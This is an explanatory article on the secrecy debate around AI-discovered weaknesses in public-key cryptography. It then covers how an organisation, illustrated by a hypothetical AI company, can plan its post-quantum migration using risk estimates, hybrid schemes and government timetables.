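The argument for secrecy is strongest for the method itself. An attack on a public-key algorithm would work against every system that uses it, and the owners of those systems can't all replace the algorithm in a week. Publishing the method would give attackers everything they need while most defenders were still working out which algorithms they use. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, accepts that the government should decide "who sees what when" in such research. He called codebreaking a "huge national security issue", according to a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

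According to two unnamed sources in the same report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, with Anthropic's on hold since October. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what ordinary customers can do with AI models in this area, and let the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

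Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Schneier expects a halt at OpenAI to help for a few months, until openly available models catch up. The companies themselves pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. (They have an interest in this argument, since they want to continue their own research.)

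How long a secret lasts depends on how many other people can rediscover it. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis from the public for about 16 years, when few people outside government worked on ciphers. Google kept its quantum circuits for elliptic curves secret, but a comparable design was public within about three months. The December findings are probably closer to Google's case. Two companies made discoveries separately while testing their models, which suggests that a third with an equally good model could do the same. One of Reuters' sources said that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates, and that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months.

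A few months of secrecy may still help. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and critical ones earlier. If the secret lasts until the summer, those companies will have lost little, though many others won't have finished by then. Secrecy also doesn't protect traffic that an adversary has already recorded.

Keeping the algorithm's name secret is harder to justify than keeping the method secret, because operators who don't know what has failed can't decide which systems to fix first. Soghoian worries that people will panic and rush to upgrade everything without the years of planning that preceded the year 2000, and that important systems will go down as a result. Ryan made a similar point about rushed key changes after the lattice papers. Bitcoin's price fell sharply on the news, although bloomingbit reported that there was no public evidence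 that anyone could use the findings to recover Bitcoin wallets' private keys.

Withholding the algorithm's name probably now slows down defenders more than attackers. The usual argument for withholding it is that naming it would tell rivals where to look. This has some merit, because knowing that an attack exists is a large part of the work of finding it. But Valsorda and Schneier have already publicly guessed which algorithm it is. A foreign laboratory risks little by acting on their guess, since at worst its models waste some time on P-256. A bank would have to spend far more to act on the same guess, and its managers may reasonably want official confirmation first.

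People are suspicious of the NSA's role because it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. If it saw new attacks first, it could use them before anyone fixed the problem. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use, and Soghoian argues that this process is biased towards secrecy. He would prefer NIST to speak for the government and cryptographers to receive briefings that they could discuss. However, the NSA did tell people to abandon the vulnerable systems quickly, which an agency that cared only about spying would not have done, because that advice reduces the value of any attack it might want to keep.

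Secrecy would also harm research. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because attacks on it have failed, and AI models are now among the most capable tools for attacking algorithms. If only people with US clearances may use them for this, everyone else will have less reason to trust the algorithms that survive, including ML-KEM, which the whole world is being told to adopt. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might even have their own work classified and lose access to it. The last comparable American attempt, the controls on encryption software in the 1990s, eventually failed.

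The AI companies might be able to settle part of the dispute without publishing the method. They could try a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did for its quantum circuits. If their attack is practical, they could also recover the private key for a public challenge set by someone else, which would provide the kind of exact witness Olejnik and Naskrecki ask for. If the attack still needs too much computation to run, it might be difficult to prove how much it needs. In either case they would have to name the algorithm, which they and the government have so far refused to do.

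## Planning defences when the date is unknown

Most defenders don't know which algorithm the AI companies have weakened, and nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break the others. Defenders still have to decide what to replace, in what order and how quickly. A common starting point is a rule from Michele Mosca, who also made the one-in-seven forecast for RSA-2048. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015), he argued that everyone needs to migrate before a large quantum computer exists, and that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time must do so even sooner.

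Under Mosca's inequality, data is exposed if x + y > z, where x is the number of years the data has to stay secret, y is the number of years the organisation needs to replace its vulnerable cryptography, and z is the number of years until an attack exists. The organisation goes on using the old encryption for up to y years, and whatever it sends on the last day has to stay secret for another x years. If the attack arrives before those x + y years are over, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still needs to be secret.

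### Three assets, two dates

A hypothetical AI company at the end of 2026 could plan for a z of either three or ten years. Three years is close to the date Scott Aaronson relayed from hardware specialists, and ten is close to the earlier of BSI's two dates. The company's weights lose most of their value in three years, but its users' conversations include medical and legal matters that should stay private for twenty years. The company needs at most a year to change the key exchange that protects both.

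The third asset is the public key burned into the company's AI chips, which they use to check that firmware has a valid signature before accepting it. Because the key can't be changed, the company would have to buy different chips and retire all the old ones, which would take eight years. No data has to stay secret here, so x is zero and the test is whether y > z.

| Asset | x | y | If z = 3 | If z = 10 |
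|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sent over a network | 3 | 1 | Exposed, by 1 year | Safe, with 6 years to spare |
| User conversations | 20 | 1 | Exposed, by 18 years | Exposed, by 11 years |
| Signing key fixed in hardware | Not applicable | 8 | Open to forgery for 5 years | Safe, with 2 years to spare |

The decision about conversations doesn't depend on the forecast. For any z below 21 years the company is already late, and each month of delay gives an eavesdropper another month of conversations to store. (Conversations that somebody has already recorded are beyond help, whatever the company does now.)

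For the weights, the forecast matters a lot. If z is 10, the company could wait six years before starting the upgrade. If z is 3, it should probably stop sending weights between sites until it has upgraded the links, or carry an AES key to the other data centre by hand instead of using public-key exchange. In practice, one TLS upgrade will often cover both weights and conversations, so the company will protect the weights early because it has to protect the conversations.

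For the hardware key, asking for post-quantum signature checking in the next chip order makes sense whichever date is right, since even the later one leaves only two years to start. Scrapping working chips early makes sense only if z is short. At z = 3, even an immediate start would be five years too late, so the company would also need protection that doesn't rely on the signature, such as strict control over who can deliver firmware to the machines.

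The inequality simplifies slightly too much, because neither y nor z is a single number. An attack may become possible at different times for different assets, since a slow quantum computer could threaten a root key years before any machine could decrypt millions of conversations. If governments can exploit in practice the weaknesses that AI models found in 2026, z may already be close to zero for some algorithms and attackers.

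Organisations can partly choose how long migration takes. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years but now expect to finish within about six months. NIST estimates that adopting the new algorithms across all deployed technology could take 10 to 20 years, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

### Replacing the date with probabilities

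A defender who can't name a date can still put rough odds on a range of dates. Suppose the attack has a 7% chance of arriving in any year before it exists. The chance that it arrives is then about 20% within three years, 52% within ten and 69% within sixteen. This timeline is later than Daniel Bernstein's estimates and roughly compatible with BSI's.

Now suppose the company can save $8 million by waiting four years to migrate, because tools will be better and it will be replacing some equipment anyway. The delay leaves four more years of traffic under the old key exchange. Suppose also that each year's traffic would cost the company $5 million if an attack arrived while that traffic was still sensitive, after allowing for the chance that nobody recorded it. These dollar figures are invented to show how the comparison works.

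| | Conversations | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that an attack arrives in time to matter | 80% | 33% |
| Expected loss from waiting four years | $16 million | $6.5 million |
| Saving from waiting | $8 million | $8 million |
| Cheaper choice | Move now | Wait |

The result for conversations holds across a wide range of assumptions. Discounting future losses at 5% a year reduces the $16 million to about $11 million, still more than the saving. Waiting becomes the better choice only if the chance of an attack falls to a little over 2% a year, and even at that rate the attack has even odds of arriving within 30 years. Someone who thinks quantum computers are mostly hype could therefore still agree with moving now.

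The result for weights is sensitive to the forecast. At a 7% chance per year, the attack has even odds of arriving within about nine and a half years, and waiting is slightly cheaper. If the forecast put even odds at a little over seven years, waiting would no longer be cheaper, and no existing forecast is precise enough to distinguish seven years from nine. Applying the inequality to the midpoint alone would hide this, because the weights would appear safe with more than five years to spare, even though the same odds give a 25% chance of an attack within four years.

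For the hardware key, a four-year delay keeps the old chips in service for years 9 to 12 as well. On these odds, the company should expect an attack to exist for about two of those four years. Whether that is worth paying to avoid depends on how much damage a forger could do with the chips, which may be far more than an attacker could do by reading a year's traffic.

These calculations also leave out who bears the loss. If somebody publishes a user's conversations in 2038, the user suffers most of the harm, and the company may no longer exist. A company that counts only its own expected costs will tend to act too late.

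### Finding the cryptography

Every plan starts with an inventory of where an organisation uses public-key cryptography, which algorithm it uses in each place and who can change it. An inventory is also the first of six steps in the NSA's advisory of 2 December 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026).

This work mostly takes staff time, which automation reduces. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House memo to civilian agencies, recommends tools that search program code for cryptographic functions and scan networks for the protocols in use. The results go into a central list called a cryptographic bill of materials. In an AI company, such tools would quickly find an old version of TLS. They would probably miss a root key inside a chip, or an RSA key used three years ago to encrypt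 the AES key for a backup of the weights, so someone also has to ask staff about such keys.

Few organisations seem ready. A US Government Accountability Office report in October 2026 found that none of the 24 federal agencies it examined had fully addressed three preparatory practices. EconoTimes lists gaps in expertise, inventories, funding and plans for testing.

### Why key exchange comes first

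Replacing key exchange is more urgent than replacing signatures because adversaries can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once an attack exists, while signatures are safe until then. Key exchange is also easier to replace gradually, because the connection between a company's server and a user's app is protected as soon as both support the new method, even if the rest of the internet never changes.

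The usual method is a hybrid. Vought describes how it works in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol:

1. The user's device sends two public values, one for an elliptic-curve exchange such as X25519 and one for ML-KEM.
2. The server replies with its own part of each exchange.
3. Both sides now share two secrets. They join them together and use the result to derive the keys that encrypt the conversation.

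An attacker has to break both the ML-KEM exchange and the elliptic-curve exchange to get the keys that encrypt the traffic. If ML-KEM failed as suddenly as SIKE did, the elliptic curve would still protect the traffic from anyone without a quantum computer or a new classical attack on the curve.

Combining ML-KEM-768 with X25519 in a hybrid key exchange adds only about 2,300 bytes to each new connection, compared with 64 bytes for X25519 alone. The added complexity is a more serious objection. Vought calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and tells agencies to study the trade-offs before using them. Valsorda recommends them anyway because so much software already supports them. Servers that still run an older version of TLS must first upgrade to version 1.3, which civilian agencies have until 2 January 2030 to support.

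### Why signatures take longer

Replacing signatures brings almost no benefit until the very end of the migration. A browser trusts more than a hundred root keys, also called trust anchors. If a bank gets a new certificate signed with ML-DSA, an attacker who can break elliptic curves can still forge a certificate in the bank's name under another root that uses a curve, and the customer's browser will accept it. The new certificate protects the bank's customers only once their browsers no longer trust any vulnerable root.

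The same applies to signed model files. A developer can sign each release with both an old scheme and ML-DSA, so that old and new software can check it. If the installing software accepts either signature, a forger needs to break only the weaker one. A proper hybrid signature requires both to be valid, which protects users but excludes anyone whose software can't check ML-DSA.

Moving to post-quantum signatures takes a long time, which is a good reason to start early even though the danger, and so the benefit, comes later. Valsorda had treated post-quantum signatures as something for later but changed his mind after the NSA's advisory. He still puts key exchange first.

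The new signatures are also much larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA has a 1,312-byte public key and a 2,420-byte signature, compared with 384 bytes each for RSA-3072 (Regenscheid, NIST, 2026). Attestation of an H100 includes five public keys and six signatures, which total about 1 kilobyte with P-384 and would total about 21 kilobytes with the smallest ML-DSA. The extra data hardly matters for a chip that proves its identity at startup, but it can slow down a phone opening a web page on a poor connection.

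### Stopgaps and agility

Larger classical keys, the NSA's stopgap for root certificates, are the easiest measure to adopt because most software already supports them. How much they help against the weaknesses found in 2026 depends on how quickly attacks using those weaknesses get harder as keys get longer, which nobody outside a small group knows. Longer keys gave SIKE almost no protection. An organisation that uses the stopgap also has to replace the same certificates twice.

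Cryptographic agility reduces y for every future change. Vought recommends setting algorithms in configuration files, so that an administrator can replace one without waiting for a software update, and using key-management systems that handle both old and new kinds of key. NIST issued updated guidance on agility in June 2026, according to its *Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

Agility can introduce a security risk. If software supports several algorithms, an attacker may be able to force a connection to use the weakest one, so administrators have to switch off those they no longer trust. Agility also doesn't reduce x. A company that could replace ML-KEM in an afternoon would still lose the secrecy of every conversation recorded before the change. Agility is therefore a much better defence against forgery than against harvesting. It has to be built in from the start, because nobody can add it later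 to a key burned into a chip.

### The timetables in force

| Who | Deadline | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems (CNSA 2.0) | 1 January 2027 | New purchases support the approved post-quantum algorithms, with some exceptions |
| | End of 2030 | Equipment that can't support them is gone |
| | End of 2031 | All systems use them, with some exceptions |
| US civilian agencies | End of 2030 | The most sensitive systems use post-quantum key exchange |
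| | End of 2031 | The same systems use post-quantum signatures |
| | 2035 | Everything else follows |
| NIST standards | After 2030 | NIST discourages RSA and elliptic curves |
| | After 2035 | NIST no longer allows them |
| Britain | 2028 | Organisations know what they have to replace and have a plan |
| | 2031 | They have moved their highest priorities |
| | 2035 | They have moved everything |
| European Union | End of 2026 | All member states have started |
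| | End of 2030 | High-risk uses have moved |
| | End of 2035 | As many other systems as feasible have moved |
| Google | 2029 | Its own systems have moved |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Their own systems have moved, critical ones earlier |

CNSA 2.0 is the NSA's list of approved algorithms for systems that handle classified or military information. It includes AES-256 and, for general-purpose public-key cryptography, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, the largest versions of the two standards (Stern, 2026). The January 2027 date applies to purchases, so it doesn't make anything already in use safer. It may still affect AI companies and chip makers quickly, because those that want to sell to agencies that run these systems have to offer compliant products. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA is starting with purchases because equipment bought without protection could later need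 "costly hardware replacement".

The memo for civilian agencies follows an executive order of 22 June 2026. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but the memo keeps 2035 for lower-priority systems. One of the memo's tests for priority resembles Mosca's x, since it covers systems with data that will still be sensitive in 2030.

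The British dates come from National Cyber Security Centre guidance published in March 2025, and the European ones from a roadmap published in June 2025. Both predate the AI findings. After the NSA's advisory, the Centre's head, Richard Horne, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised most users to take "a measured approach".

NIST's transition dates are about to change. Moody and colleagues published the final version of their transition report in October 2026, two years after the draft, and kept the draft's dates of 2030 and 2035. Five weeks later, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and said it was urgent to re-examine earlier projections. According to Soghoian, NIST also promised in that statement a more aggressive schedule soon.

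If z is 3 years, the attack becomes possible at the end of 2029. Google's date would then be just in time for signatures, and every government deadline except the one for new purchases would be too late for the most sensitive systems. If z is 10 years, all of these dates would be early enough to prevent forgery, but too late for data that has to stay secret for twenty years, because the safe date for protecting that data has already passed.

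An AI company that rents its computers also depends on its cloud provider's timetable. Paoletto reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have all backed the government's call for speed, so their customers may get some of the upgrade without doing much themselves. Customers should still check what the upgrade covers, because a provider can upgrade the connection to its own servers without changing the customer's software, certificates or signed models.

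### Speed against the risk of a botched migration

Nearly everyone supports moving to the new algorithms. Geller reports that even the experts urging calm told businesses to adopt them quickly. The disagreement is over how much risk to take during the transition.

Soghoian, who fears outages, also expects a rushed migration to cost far more than a planned one. He gives no figures, but cites a recent failure at the US aviation regulator as an example of what network changes can do. Valsorda, by contrast, wants the full transition to come before all other work on cryptography, though he adds that flaws that let attackers run code remotely might still matter more. This reservation is sensible because the engineers who replace certificates would often otherwise be fixing those flaws.

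Using the invented figures from earlier, suppose a company can migrate in 6 months with a 10% chance of an outage that costs $30 million, or in 18 months with a 2% chance. Hurrying adds $2.4 million to the expected cost of outages but protects one more year of conversations, worth about $3.9 million, so it is the better plan. If the rushed project had a 15% chance of an outage, the two plans would have the same expected cost. If the company had only weights to protect, the extra year would be worth about $1.3 million, and the slower plan would be better.

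The most urgent change, adopting hybrid key exchange, is also the easiest to undo. A company can turn it on for 1% of its users, look for failed connections, and turn it off again if something breaks. Removing an old trust anchor is much riskier, because any device that depends on it and can't update itself will stop working, possibly for good. A company could reasonably rush the key exchange and take longer to remove old trust anchors, provided it starts work on removing them now.

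### How far to rely on structured lattices

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use structured lattices, so one mathematical discovery could weaken both. CNSA 2.0 relies on them for all general-purpose key exchange and signatures. Anthropic's lattice attack doesn't come close to breaking either, but it gives cautious defenders a reason to have an alternative that doesn't depend on structured lattices.

CIRG has three recommendations for organisations besides continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography:

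- Use the highest security level that each application can support.
- Consider hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics.
- Design systems so that people can replace any one scheme quickly.

Moving key exchange from ML-KEM-768 to ML-KEM-1024, the highest level, adds little overhead (less than 900 bytes per connection), and the higher rank makes Anthropic's attack even less practical.

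The advice on hybrids goes further than the usual combination of X25519 and ML-KEM. These rest on different mathematics, but a quantum computer would easily break X25519, so an attacker who had one and could also break ML-KEM would be able to read everything. A stronger combination would pair ML-KEM with a different kind of post-quantum scheme, such as HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes and which NIST selected as a backup in 2025. CIRG also wants NIST and other bodies to standardise a wider variety of schemes, even less efficient ones. It asks AI companies to report which systems resisted their attacks and how hard they tried, because a failed attack is useful evidence only if other people hear about it.

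The argument against all this is that every extra scheme is slower, larger and one more thing to get wrong. EconoTimes quotes Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum project: "there's not one strategy that fits all use cases." He is probably right, as the AI company's three assets illustrate.

Weights travel over a small number of connections that carry terabytes each, so the company can use the most conservative scheme available. FrodoKEM, the unstructured alternative, would add about 19 kilobytes to each connection, or one part in 100 million of a two-terabyte transfer. The company also controls both ends, so it doesn't have to wait for browser makers to support it.

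For the hardware key, hash-based signatures are an attractive choice. They rely only on the strength of a hash function, so a discovery about lattices wouldn't affect them. SLH-DSA, NIST's general-purpose standard of this kind, signs slowly and produces signatures of roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes. A firmware key signs only a few updates a year, so that's no great burden. NIST is drafting smaller versions for keys that sign rarely. CNSA 2.0 already approves two other hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, for software and firmware. (Both need careful record-keeping, because they use up a one-time key with each signature, and using one twice can let an attacker forge others.)

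Conversations are hard to protect because they need secrecy for the longest time and travel over a huge number of short connections, often to browsers the company doesn't control. Long-term doubts about structured lattices therefore matter most for them. For now, the practical choice is a hybrid of ML-KEM and elliptic-curve key exchange. A company that makes its own app could add a second post-quantum scheme there without waiting for anyone else.

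### Events that should change the plan

Valsorda advises preparing for the possibility that attacks on elliptic curves or RSA improve within weeks or months. A company can do this by agreeing in advance which events would change its plan and what it would do. These are suggestions for the AI company in the example:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Governments or the AI companies name the weakened algorithm and give a practical cost for the attack | Stop using it for key exchange at once, replace the certificates that depend on it, and assume that recorded traffic is readable |
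| Somebody outside the original companies publishes a similar attack | The same, and assume that criminals will soon have it |
| Somebody recovers the private key for a public challenge at a size in use | The same, even if nobody explains the method |
| The named attack turns out to save only a few bits of work | Go back to the planned pace for signatures and keep the date for key exchange |
| NIST publishes its faster schedule | Change the dates in contracts with suppliers |
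| A quantum computer solves a 512-bit discrete logarithm with full error correction | Retire vulnerable hardware early and remove the remaining old roots |
| Other cryptographers confirm an attack that brings ML-KEM below its claimed strength | Add a second post-quantum scheme to every connection that carries long-lived secrets |
| Somebody proves that lattice attacks must get much harder as the rank rises | Drop plans for the second scheme where it is expensive |
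| Test upgrades cause more failures than expected | Slow the rollout for that system and restrict access to it in the meantime |

The plan should not change solely because of a larger count of physical qubits, a factoring record set with specially chosen primes, a lower resource estimate that assumes hardware nobody has built, or an unchecked paper claiming to have broken lattice-based cryptography.

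A trigger is useful only if it gives more warning time than the response takes. A well-prepared company can turn off a weak key exchange in days, so it can wait for evidence before doing so. The 512-bit test might come only a year or two before an attack on real keys, which is enough time to remove some old roots but far too little to replace chips on an eight-year cycle. The company therefore has to decide on its next chip order using its current estimate of the odds.
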